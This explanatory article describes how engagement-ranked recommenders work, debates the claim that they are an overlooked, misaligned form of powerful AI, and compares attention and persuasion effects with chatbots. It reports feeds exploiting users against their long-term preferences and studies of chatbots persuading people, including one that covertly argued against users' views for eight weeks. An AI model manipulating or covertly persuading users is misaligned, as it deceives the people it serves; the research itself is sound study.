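# Engagement-Optimizing Recommenders and AI Influence over Human Behavior

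## How a recommender decides what people see

A recommender system, or recommender, is a machine-learning system that picks and orders items for each user from a large catalogue of videos, posts, songs, products or ads. Amazon ran the first widely known large recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but social media platforms adopted the technique only in the 2010s, according to Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Most large platforms now rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, as *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) documents. Engagement means measured user behavior: watch time, clicks, likes, shares, sessions and return visits.

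Some writers argue that recommenders keep improving with more computation, and that this gives AI an underrated power over human attention and preferences. Judging that argument requires knowing something about how a recommender works, especially what it optimizes and which of its effects anyone measures.

### One request, from catalogue to screen

The code that X, formerly Twitter, published for its For You feed shows how the system selects posts (X, 2026). When a user opens the app and it requests a new feed, the system fetches the user's recent history, including the posts they liked, replied to and shared, and the accounts they follow. It then collects candidate posts, some of them from followed accounts. To find the rest, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post on the platform, and the system takes the posts whose numbers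 best match the user's. Engineers call this step retrieval. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

Retrieval has to use little computation per item, because the catalogue is enormous and the user is waiting. Zou and Sun (2025), in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, reviewed 228 papers on deployed systems and trace the division into stages to this limit, because a method that ranks better but takes minutes to answer is useless. On Facebook's short-video feed, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* (2026), a lightweight model narrows the field to roughly 10 to 100 reels. A fairly crude model therefore discards nearly everything before the sophisticated one runs.

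The larger model then predicts what this user would do with each surviving candidate. X's model estimates the probability of 15 actions, from liking and replying to blocking the author or reporting the post. The Reels models estimate how long the person will watch, whether they will finish, whether they will hide the reel and whether they will keep watching other reels afterwards. Narayanan describes the basis for such predictions as how similar users engaged with similar posts. The models rely on these patterns in behavior, with very little psychology programmed in. Their predictions are often wrong about any one person. Narayanan put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are much better in the aggregate, at finding the few thousand people who will care about an obscure video.

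A formula called the value model combines the predictions into one score for each candidate, and the system ranks the candidates by score. X also lowers the scores of repeated authors so that one account does not fill the screen.

As the user scrolls, the platform logs the response to each item, and the log becomes training data for the next version of the model. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a ranking model that learned to tell clicked impressions from unclicked ones (an impression is one showing of a video's thumbnail). Each clicked impression was weighted by the number of seconds the person watched, and each unclicked one counted as 1. If YouTube shows a thumbnail 100 times, and two people click and watch for 300 seconds each, the clicked impressions have a total weight of 600 and the unclicked ones 98, so the model learns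 odds of 600/98, or about 6.1. The true average is 600/100, or 6 seconds of watching per impression. The two figures are close when clicks are rare, so the odds serve as an estimate of expected watch time.

Retraining creates a feedback loop because users can respond only to what they see, and the previous model chose much of what they saw. YouTube's engineers therefore trained the part of their system that selects candidate videos using all watches, including those on other websites, not just those that came from its recommendations. Otherwise, they wrote, new videos would hardly surface.

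### The value model

In its basic form the value model is a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted action)

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give this formula for Instagram Feed in *Baseline and Incremental* and add that the deployed version also multiplies some groups of terms. X uses the same sum, with negative weights on blocks, mutes and reports.

For example, a hypothetical platform might rank two videos by giving each 1 point per expected second of watching, 100 points for a like and 500 for a share.

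| | Expected watch time | Probability of a like | Probability of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 40 s (40 points) | 0.02 (2 points) | 0.001 (0.5 points) | 42.5 |
| Video B | 25 s (25 points) | 0.05 (5 points) | 0.02 (10 points) | 40 |

Video A ranks first. Now suppose the platform doubles the share weight to 1,000. Video A's score rises only to 43, while Video B's rises to 50, so Video B ranks first. The viewer and the model's predictions are the same as before. The order changed because people at the company chose a different objective.

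Real weights have changed by far more than a factor of two. In 2018 Facebook adopted a score for "meaningful social interactions", meant to favor friends and family over media and brands, and gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. By 2019 the company had found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Narayanan, who reconstructed this history from leaked documents, conjectures that the change backfired too, because comments kept a high weight and divisive posts attract comments. The episode suggests that a company can choose its weights freely and still not foresee what they will promote.

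At Instagram an automated search now tunes the weights, by trying settings on live users and moving toward those that raise a few "north-star" metrics. Staff choose the metrics and design the terms. Because the value model is a formula and not a trained network, Chen and colleagues write, a new term ships in hours and comes out again just as fast. Outsiders rarely see any of this. When Twitter released its code in 2023, the weights were not in it: the company kept them in a separate file because they changed so often, and had to publish them separately, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

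### From ratings to watch time

Early recommenders relied on what users said they liked. Netflix asked users for ratings of one to five stars, and in 2006 it released 100 million ratings from half a million users and offered a million dollars for the most accurate prediction algorithm. Ratings are appealing because they record a considered judgment, but they are scarce. YouTube had thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and surveys, but its engineers trained on completed watches because there was "orders of magnitude more" of that data. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million responses, assuming that videos last 20 seconds and half are skipped. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, add two reasons from the research literature for using behavioral data. One person's three stars may be equivalent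 to another's four, and behavior shows what people do, which may differ from what they say.

A recommender still has to turn behavior into a metric, and YouTube's first choice worked poorly. Until 2012, its suggestions favored videos that drew clicks, and creators had learned to attract them with misleading thumbnails. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* compared this approach to recommending a TV show because many people flipped past it while channel surfing. That year the company switched to watch time, counting both the video itself and the viewing that followed. Cristos Goodrow of YouTube recalled in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%, while total watch time went up.

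Gamba and colleagues find that the literature explains YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time both as a way to serve viewers and as a way to raise revenue. Ranking by clicks rewarded deception, and longer sessions leave room for more ads. YouTube's announcement, *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), contains both explanations. It treats more watching as a sign of happier viewers, mentions new revenue for YouTube's partners, and notes that the average household still watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had "a lot of growing to do".

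Watch time also includes viewing that people regret, which YouTube wants to avoid. Goodrow admits to having stayed up late watching random videos when there were better things to do. YouTube brought back star ratings, asking samples of viewers to rate videos from one to five, and counts only viewing rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so most of the ratings are a model's predictions of what they would have said. Elsewhere, platforms have moved toward more passive signals. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased to find that Twitter's formula apparently ignored whether a user lingered on a post, since people linger on things they would never endorse. In 2026 the actions that X predicted included lingering, under the name "dwell".

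### Testing changes on live users

A platform decides whether a new version of its recommender is better by running an A/B test. It randomly assigns live users to the old version or the new one, then compares the two groups' behavior. The lift is the percentage change that the test attributes to the new version. If users of the old version average 20 sessions a week and users of the new one average 20.1, the lift in sessions is 0.5%.

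Chen and colleagues describe three launches at Instagram that raised sessions by between 0.030% and 0.066%. A small experiment could not distinguish such small changes from noise. In their later tests, each group received 3% of Instagram's traffic, which was enough to measure the change in sessions to within about 0.02 percentage points over a week. The researchers add that even a small relative gain matters in practice at Instagram's scale.

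Sessions are a proxy, a measurable quantity that the company optimizes in place of something it wants but cannot easily measure. A company wants loyal users and revenue, but it cannot use either goal directly to choose which of two videos to show next. It therefore uses proxies in layers, with predicted likes and seconds standing in for sessions, and sessions standing in for daily active users. The Instagram team prefers sessions because the user has to come back for each one, which makes the number hard to inflate by reordering posts.

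A recommender can increase one kind of activity without much changing how often people come back. One change at Instagram raised impressions by 0.665% and left sessions flat, but Meta launched it anyway for the mix of content it produced. In another case, some users' value model included terms that reward posts a viewer is likely to share outside the app. These users shared 59% more than users whose value model lacked those terms, but their sessions rose by only 0.088%.

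A/B tests have limits too, and the gains they measure can fade. One Instagram term launched on a 0.066% gain in sessions, but the gain had vanished after eight more weeks of tuning. Effects that take months to appear are even harder to measure, because most tests are short and the product keeps changing. Facebook did run one long test on notifications, and found that sending more of them raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. This is partly why it is hard to estimate how any given weight affects retention (whether and how soon users come back), though some platforms now train models directly for long-term reward. A/B tests also cannot detect harm that falls on everyone. Narayanan points out that if a feed damages public debate, the control group is affected too.

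Within those limits, companies can reliably improve a recommender by scaling up its model. A scaling law is a regular relation between a model's computation, data or size and its measured performance. Researchers established such laws for language models in 2020. They also hold for recent recommenders that treat a user's history as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats text as a sequence of words. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaTTE*, found that each tenfold increase in computation reduced the prediction error of Meta's ad model by a roughly equal amount. Meta credits the deployed system with 4.3% more conversions, such as purchases, on Facebook Feed and Reels. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) tested more than 40 changes to recommendation models and found that performance still followed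 a power law after each one, though with different coefficients. Scaling can also increase revenue. In *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026), the revenue lift in live tests rose from 2.13% to 4.43% across four models ranging from 30 million to 320 million parameters. However, the laws mainly describe error in predicting behavior, and a model can become better at predicting what people will do without becoming better at changing it.

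### Time, beliefs and lasting preferences

Claims that recommenders influence people mix together at least three effects. The first is the effect on how long people stay, what they open, and what they share. Platforms log all of this and can establish cause with A/B tests, so there is plenty of evidence, though companies hold most of it.

The log does not directly record effects on beliefs, including political views. A person may watch an hour of flat-earth videos for amusement without believing any of it, or pick up a falsehood from a ten-second clip. Satisfaction surveys do not measure these effects either, since, as Goodrow concedes, viewers may report being very satisfied with a video that claims the Earth is flat. Researchers have to ask people what they believe, and to learn whether the feed was responsible, they need to change it for some people and not for others.

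The hardest effect to identify is a preference shift, a lasting change in what a user likes or wants caused by what the system showed. Two recommendations described in Goodrow's post show why. After Goodrow watched a classic college football game, YouTube recommended other highlights from the same era, which served a decades-old taste. It also recommended the video blogger Tyler Oakley to Goodrow's eldest daughter, because many people who watched one of her favorite channels also watched Oakley, and she became a big fan. Her enthusiasm may have been new, or the system may have found something she was always going to like. The viewing records would look much the same in either case, with a recommendation, a click, and then many more views of similar videos. Telling the two apart requires knowing what she would have come to enjoy without the recommendation and whether her liking would outlast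 it.

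## The argument that recommenders are an overlooked form of powerful AI

The argument comes in several versions, and few writers defend all of it. Put together from their texts, it has five premises:

1. Recommenders mediate more human attention than any other kind of AI.
2. Recommenders are goal-directed, meaning that they choose actions for their expected effect on an objective, including effects that come later.
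3. Recommenders improve with more computation, and the improvement moves behavior.
4. Moving behavior on this scale changes what people believe and want.
5. Lawmakers and safety researchers pay recommenders too little attention.

If all five premises hold, recommenders are a powerful form of AI that people overlook. But the premises can fail separately. Recommenders could take up a great deal of attention, pursue engagement and improve every year without changing what anyone believes or wants. They would then strongly influence how people spend their evenings without having much effect on how they vote. Neglect affects whether more people should work on recommenders, but not how powerful they are.

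### What the proponents argue

In 2019 Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon posted *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people debate which problems most deserve money and careers. It is the most detailed statement of the argument and one of the oldest. They called the effort to raise clicks and time spent "one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world", with thousands of engineers and a significant fraction of global computing power behind it. They argued that those metrics correlate only weakly with what users care about. An aligned recommender would serve what people would want if they had more information and more time to think. A user might tell it in ordinary words that they hoped to get fit or see more of their friends, and it would adjust its recommendations slightly to help.

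Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spend 2.4 billion hours a day on recommender-driven sites, or 100 million person-years every year. If aligned recommenders would make that time 1% better, the direct harm from current ones is equivalent to losing a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% is a guess. They allowed that the total could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and Vendrov added a note expressing very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

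Vendrov and Nixon put more weight on how aligning recommenders could help align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Recommenders and AGI share some technical problems, such as resisting manipulation by adversaries, learning from feedback that people give in words, and explaining their choices. Recommenders already had billions of users, so researchers could quickly find out which solutions worked. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve between 1% and 10% of the AGI alignment problem. Their argument was stronger in 2019, when no chatbot had a mass audience and recommenders were the obvious place to test such methods on ordinary people.

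They also argued that companies had not already built something users would like better because the research is difficult and its benefits would spread well beyond whoever paid for it, so companies underinvest. They thought fewer than 100 people worldwide worked on the problem full-time, and that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could get companies to take over the work three years sooner. They gave a 30% chance that this picture was wrong in a way that would undermine the whole analysis.

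The post blamed recommenders for damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization on weak evidence. In the comments, Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, reviewed the four sources behind these claims. Two were news articles, one was a paper on what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one was a paper on phones and cognitive capacity whose result might have had as much to do with email. In 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note that conceded the evidence was weak and speculative but said their main argument did not depend on it. Their case therefore rests on attention, optimization and neglect (premises 1, 2 and 5), and does not need the claim about beliefs and preferences.

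Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, base nearly all of their argument on the claim that recommenders are an overlooked form of powerful AI. In their 2023 talk "The AI Dilemma", they described social media as humanity's first contact with AI. They called it "curation AI", as opposed to the "creation AI" of generative models such as GPT-3. They said humanity lost this first contact and listed the damage, including addiction, shortened attention spans, polarization, fake news and the breakdown of democracy. They also said humanity lost in a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Harari, *Yuval Harari on Threats to Humanity Posed by A.I* (2023).

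The talk presents the listed harms as settled, although commenters on Vendrov and Nixon's post had already cited conflicting studies on polarization and research that found weaker links between digital technology and low well-being.

Harris repeated the claim in The Diary Of CEO's interview *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), where he described the system behind a feed as a "very simple baby AI" that people failed to notice because they called it social media. This version of the argument hardly depends on scaling, because if a simple system did so much damage, its power came from its position between people and what they see, and a more capable model would only add to that power.

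At least one prominent group of critics has moved on from social media, which gives some support to the claim that recommenders are overlooked. In early 2023, people inside AI labs called Harris and Raskin to warn them about what was coming. Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, said in a 2026 episode that Harris and the organization then shifted their attention completely from social media to AI safety. But social media already had many criters before then. *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary featuring Harris, reached 100 million people by its promoters' count, and the European Union's Digital Services Act treats recommenders as a potential systemic risk, as *Beyond Algorethics* (2025) notes.

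In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called social media feeds "an example of misaligned AI". He wrote that the algorithms are extremely good at keeping people scrolling, and that they do it by exploiting something in the brain that overrides long-term preferences. This supports the premise that recommenders pursue a bad goal. It gives less support to the premise that they cause lasting change, because a person who stays up scrolling may still value sleep the next morning. The computer scientist Stuart Russell goes further, arguing that a system built to maximize clicks will learn to change its users.

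The argument from scaling came later, after language models had shown how much could be gained from more computation. Its proponents think recommenders are in some ways better suited to scaling than language models. A chatbot writes its answer one piece at a time, while a recommender mostly predicts what the user will do next. Developers train a language model to predict text and then have to do more work to make it useful, whereas a platform can train a recommender directly on the clicks that bring in money. Language models have also already been trained on much of the public text on the internet, but people produce new behavioral data every time they open an app. On this view, nearly every worry about language models applies more strongly to recommenders, and governance has concentrated on language models partly because outside researchers have no good public recommenders to study.

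These advantages are real but smaller than they look. Clicks are also a proxy, as YouTube's trouble with misleading thumbnails showed, and the behavioral data mostly record responses to what the system selected. One-step prediction poses a problem for the argument as a whole. A recommender that predicts only the user's next response does not account for how its choices affect the user later. This makes it easier to scale but also less goal-directed in the sense that premise 2 requires.

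### How much optimization power a recommender has

Optimization power means how strongly a system can steer outcomes toward those that score high on its objective. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), proposed a way to put a number on it. Rank every possible outcome by the objective, then find what share of them are at least as good as the outcome the system achieved:

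optimization power in bits = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

If a system gets the second-best of eight possible outcomes, 2/8 of the outcomes are at least as good as the one it got, which comes to 2 bits of optimisation power. Each additional bit halves that share. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives the example of a one-in-a-million result, which comes to 19.9 bits.

By this measure, a recommender that finds the highest-scoring video among a million does about 20 bits of selection each time. This is easy to achieve. A lightweight retrieval model that cuts the million videos to 100 does 13.3 of the 20 bits, leaving 6.6 for the sophisticated model. If the objective were recency, showing the newest video would also score 20 bits. One commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the figure seemed to depend on the size of the problem space more than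 on anything else. The complaint is fair for recommenders, because choosing the top video from a large catalogue always produces a large number.

Those 20 bits also describe videos, and the argument is about people. Suppose a new version of a recommender raises the chance that a user watches the next video from 0.50 to 0.52. Relative entropy measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and here it gives

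0.52 × log₂(0.52/0.50) + 0.48 × log₂(0.48/0.50) ≈ 0.0012 bits

This is about 17,000 times smaller than 20 bits. Yudkowsky's own measure, averaged over watching and not watching, gives a larger but still tiny gain of 0.02 bits. A move from 0.50 to 0.52 is a 4% lift, which would be very large by industry standards. The three Instagram launches that Chen and colleagues described each raised sessions by less than 0.07%.

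A defender of the argument can reasonably object that the example compares one good recommender with another. Every such measure depends on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise. If the user would have watched a randomly chosen video with a probability of only 0.01, then raising the probability to 0.50 is a change of 2.3 bits, about 2,000 times the change in the first comparison. Even so, 2.3 bits is far less than the 20 bits of selection. Information theory makes those 20 bits an upper limit on the change in what the user does, and the actual change can be much smaller.

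A random video is also the wrong default for measuring influence over a person's life. Without the recommender, that person might have searched for something, followed a friend's link or turned on the television, and nobody knows those probabilities well. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, argued that finding the right default is essentially the entire problem. That seems correct for recommenders, because comparing a feed with random videos leads to very different conclusions about its power than comparing it with last month's feed, even if both calculations are correct.

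Bits also don't measure what is at stake. In Yudkowsky's example, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly takes one bit. Two extra percentage points matter far more in a close election than for a cat video. The calculation shows only that strong selection over content doesn't necessarily give a recommender strong control over people.

*Selection vs Control* (2019) helps to explain why a system that is good at ranking videos may not be good at changing people's politics. It argues that people use the word "optimizer" for two different things, selection and control. *Control vs Selection* illustrates the difference with a device that could teleport its owner to any point in space and back until it found the target, and a heat-seeking missile, which has to keep steering along a single path. Ranking videos is like using the teleporter, since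 the system can score many candidates before the user sees any of them. Changing a person's politics over five years would be more like steering the missile, since the system gets one attempt per person and can't go back to try a different feed, while other influences keep affecting the person.

### Narrow systems, small effects and the option to leave

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimization across domains, and by that standard a recommender has very little. It can choose and rank items, but it has no general knowledge to draw on when circumstances change, and it makes no plans outside its app. In the exchange with Vendrov and Nixon, Shah similarly argued that the alignment problem concerns systems that deliberately plan in situations they have not met before, and that recommenders do not do this. The reply was that some recommenders use reinforcement learning, or trial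 and error guided by reward, and can carry out complex new sequences of actions. Shah asked how anyone knew that, since most such systems seemed to repeat what had worked in the past.

Other defenders answer that a system can perform a simple task without being simple, and can be dangerous without having grand aims. Both points are true, but they don't make recommenders a special concern, because an AGI could do everything a recommender does and more. Their stronger answer is that a narrow set of actions can still matter when the system is deployed very widely. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) counts recommenders among the most widely deployed algorithmic systems, shaping what billions of people see and buy every day. The narrowness is also less limiting than it seems, because people supply the abilities the system lacks. A recommender that cannot write headlines can still reward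 creators who write the kind it ranks highly, and they will write more of them.

Scale is also the usual answer to the objection that each effect is tiny. If a billion people each become two percentage points more likely to watch something, 20 million more of them will watch it. Vendrov and Nixon's figure of a million years of healthy life similarly comes from multiplying a 1% loss by an enormous amount of time. This reasoning is sound as long as the small effects point the same way. Effects on time spent usually do, since platforms push nearly everyone to spend more. Effects on political beliefs may not. A feed that moved half its users slightly left and half slightly right would have a large total effect but no net effect on an election, though it might leave the country more divided.

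Shah argued that without a clear problem to fix, a change to a recommender might do harm or good, and that having a billion users raises the stakes without making it clearer which. Vendrov and Nixon's side replied that some changes, such as ranking by what users endorse on reflection, would probably help even if recommenders were doing no harm. Shah was not persuaded, suggesting for instance that people might judge their own habits too harshly and remove so much of the fun that nobody wanted to use the product. The argument from scale also applies to other AI systems. Altman warned that a small misalignment in ChatGPT could do great harm across hundreds of millions of people.

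Finally, no one has to use a recommender. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender argued this in the comments on *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. The engineer wrote that Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, not hours watched, so as long as people pay for what they want, the company has reason to give it to them. The engineer added that users would certainly prefer Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations to random ones. Another commenter was less sure, having tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more time on the site than the commenter wanted.

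The engineer's argument works best for a service that bills monthly, because each bill gives users an occasion to reconsider. A free app funded by advertising sends no bill, and it earns more the longer its users stay. People can also have reasons to stay that are unrelated to the quality of the recommendations. Harris and Raskin observed that an 18-year-old without a Snapchat or Instagram account is socially excluded, so a teenager may accept the feed to keep up with friends. The option to leave still limits what a platform can do to people who dislike the result, but it offers less protection against a change in preferences, because someone who has come to like what the feed provides has no reason to go.

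## How much human attention goes through recommenders and through chatbots

The first premise of the argument is that recommenders mediate more human attention than any other kind of AI. This was hardly in doubt in 2019, but by 2026 more than a billion people used conversational AI such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so the premise needs checking. The comparison requires multiplying the number of users by the average minutes they spend per day, but good figures for the minutes are scarce.

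### What counts as mediated attention

Mediated attention is the time people spend on material that an AI system selected, ranked or wrote for them. Watching TikTok counts toward recommenders and reading an answer from ChatGPT counts toward chatbots, but a lot of screen time is harder to assign. Someone who searches YouTube for a way to fix a tap has chosen the subject, but a model ranked the results and may well choose the next video. A friend's post appears because the user follows the friend, but the recommender put it at the top of the feed. Asking an assistant a question inside a social media app is chatbot use, though a meter that tracks time by app will log it as social media.

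People also use two screens at once. *Adults Will Spend 16 Minutes per Day With GenAI in 2026* (2026), an estimate by the market research firm EMARKETER, counts an hour on the phone in front of the television as an hour of each.

The available figures are broken down by app or website, so social media time has to serve as a proxy for recommender time. It includes time spent on private messages and posting, and leaves out recommender use on Netflix, Spotify and online shops.

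### The United States

EMARKETER estimates that the average American adult will spend 16 minutes a day with generative AI platforms in 2026, and that the average among users will be 32 minutes. Total media time is 13 hours and 26 minutes a day, according to EMARKETER's *AI fuels more desktop use while TV keeps its sports advantage*, so AI platforms take up about 2% of it. S&P Global's *Social media in the US is still driven by a generational divide* (2025) reports an average of 2.4 hours (144 minutes) a day on social media, nine times the 16-minute average for AI platforms.

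The two numbers come from different methods. EMARKETER based its estimate on company reports, interviews and other firms' research, and averaged it over all adults, including those who never use a chatbot. S&P Global surveyed 2,500 adult internet users about their own habits in September 2025. Leaving out people who are offline raises the social media average a little, and people can overestimate or underestimate their own screen time. The survey also covered Discord and Facebook Messenger, where people spend much of their time talking to each other. EMARKETER counted only "native" AI platforms, which presumably excludes AI features inside other products.

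The average AI use of 16 minutes across all adults and 32 minutes among users implies that half of adults are users. This matches a Pew Research Center survey finding that about half of American adults use chatbots, reported by McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

The comparison would also hold if the estimates were considerably off. If only half of social media time went to ranked items, the ratio would still be 4.5 to 1. Time spent on ranked items would equal time spent on chatbots only if ranked items made up 11% of social media time.

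Lazer, Ozturan and colleagues (2026), in *How Americans Spend Their Time Online*, analyzed desktop browsing data from volunteers' computers instead of relying on self-reports. Social media took 25.3% of the time and language-model tools 2.9%, a ratio of 8.7 to 1. This is close to the 9 to 1 ratio, but partly by luck. The data leave out phones, where people do much of their scrolling, while writing and coding with AI are easier with a large screen and a keyboard. A count that included phones would probably show a wider gap.

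### A rough global estimate

Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). ChatGPT had over a billion monthly users in June (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*), and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September (*DevDay 2026 Recap*). Alphabet said in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users (PPC Land, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*).

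The minutes in the table below are assumptions. Meta's count includes people who use only WhatsApp or Messenger, so the average time in its feeds could be as low as 15 minutes. The upper value of 45 minutes fits the S&P Global survey, in which half of Facebook and Instagram users reported spending less than an hour a day on those platforms. For ChatGPT, the upper value of 15 minutes comes from OpenAI's statement that teenagers average less than that, reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The range for Gemini is lower because a monthly count includes many people who rarely open the app.

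| Service | Users | Assumed minutes per day | Billion hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's feeds | 3.64 billion daily | 15–45 | 0.9–2.7 |
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion weekly | 5–15 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Gemini | 1 billion monthly | 2–10 | 0.03–0.17 |

At the midpoints of the estimated ranges, people spend about six times as much time on Meta's feeds as on the two chatbots together. The ratio could be as low as 2 to 1 or as high as 20 to 1. Even if every weekly ChatGPT user spent 32 minutes a day on it, as active AI users in the United States do, the total would be 0.64 billion hours a day, still below the bottom of Meta's range.

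The table has no row for YouTube or TikTok, so it understates the recommender side considerably. British adults average 51 minutes a day on YouTube, not counting television sets, according to Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025). Every billion people who watched that much would add 0.85 billion hours a day, nearly three times the midpoint for both chatbots. In the S&P Global survey, two-thirds of TikTok's users said they spend more than an hour a day there, and half a billion people at one hour each would add another 0.5 billion hours. Including other chatbots would raise the chatbot total, though probably by much less. These figures are compatible with Vendrov and Nixon's 2019 figure of 2.4 billion hours a day on recommender-driven sites.

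So the premise holds for time spent. The exact ratio is uncertain, but only large errors, all in the same direction, would reverse this conclusion.

### Growth and age

Chatbots are catching up from a very low base. EMARKETER's *Generative AI is the fastest-growing screen time activity* notes that generative AI is also the smallest activity the firm tracks. Total time in generative AI apps grew more than 100-fold in three years, according to Sensor Tower data in Webrazzi's *Yapay zeka uygulamalarında geçirilen süre üç yılda 100 katın üzerinde arttı* (2026). That is about 4.6-fold a year. Chatbot use is very unlikely to keep growing that fast until it passes 144 minutes, even though getting there from 16 would take less than a year and a half. The three years start within a year of ChatGPT's launch, when almost any growth looked enormous. Half of American adults already use chatbots, so much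 of the further growth in the United States would have to come from longer use.

There is little sign that chatbots are taking time away from feeds. EMARKETER found that AI added screen time without reducing time spent on other media. In the S&P Global surveys, social media use fell from 2.7 hours in 2023 to 2.4 in 2025, but among Gen Z adults it rose from 4.5 hours to 5.1. Meta's daily users grew by 3% in a year. Only the companies' own tests can show how much of the growth in feeds comes from better models.

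Young adults use both recommenders and chatbots more than older adults do. Gen Z adults spend nearly twice as long on social media as millennials, and about three times as long as older generations. In Lazer and colleagues' desktop data, people under 30 spent 13% of their time on YouTube and 3% on ChatGPT, compared with 6% and less than 1% for people over 65. Facebook was the exception, with 2% of the younger group's time and 14% of the older group's. Ofcom found that British children aged 8 to 14 spend about 48 minutes a day on YouTube, so recommenders seem to get more attention than chatbots among the young as well. Some teenagers use chatbots much more than average, however. OpenAI put the share of teenagers who use ChatGPT for more than three hours straight at under 2%, which could still be a lot of people.

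### Whether minutes measure influence

A few minutes of conversation can be enough to shift an opinion. The best evidence is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Averaged across conditions, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. In a follow-up with people who had talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

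The same study shows why minutes are a poor unit. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from GPT-4o, which takes about a minute, instead of having a conversation. The message moved participants by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10, a difference of 2.94 points, or 41%. The message was therefore far more persuasive per minute, but we shouldn't expect nine such messages in a row to move a person by 63 points.

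One of the methods in the study closely resembles a recommender. At each turn, a second model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's opinion, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points for open-source models and about 0.6 for commercial ones. To train the scoring model, the researchers needed 56,283 conversations with people whose beliefs they had also surveyed. To rank posts this way, a social media platform would have to survey its users on a similar scale or find a proxy.

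Personalization, which recommenders are built for, added only 0.43 points on average. This is some evidence against the idea that knowing a person well makes it easy to change their views. But the models were given only opinions and demographic details, while a platform has years of data on each user's behavior.

Voters' candidate preferences seem harder to shift than their views on single policies, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 election to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average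 effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by a little over two points. Shifts in Canada and Poland averaged ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. About a third of the effect remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political settings.

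Later models did better still, but their effects also faded. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and found AI more persuasive by 4.6 points. Its advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54, and when the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

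In all these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion without that advantage. Its 3,160 participants used a chatbot built for the study, with the usual features, for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fit. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end of the study, a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions in another group by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on a $1,500 monthly income, the covert arguments would shift support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

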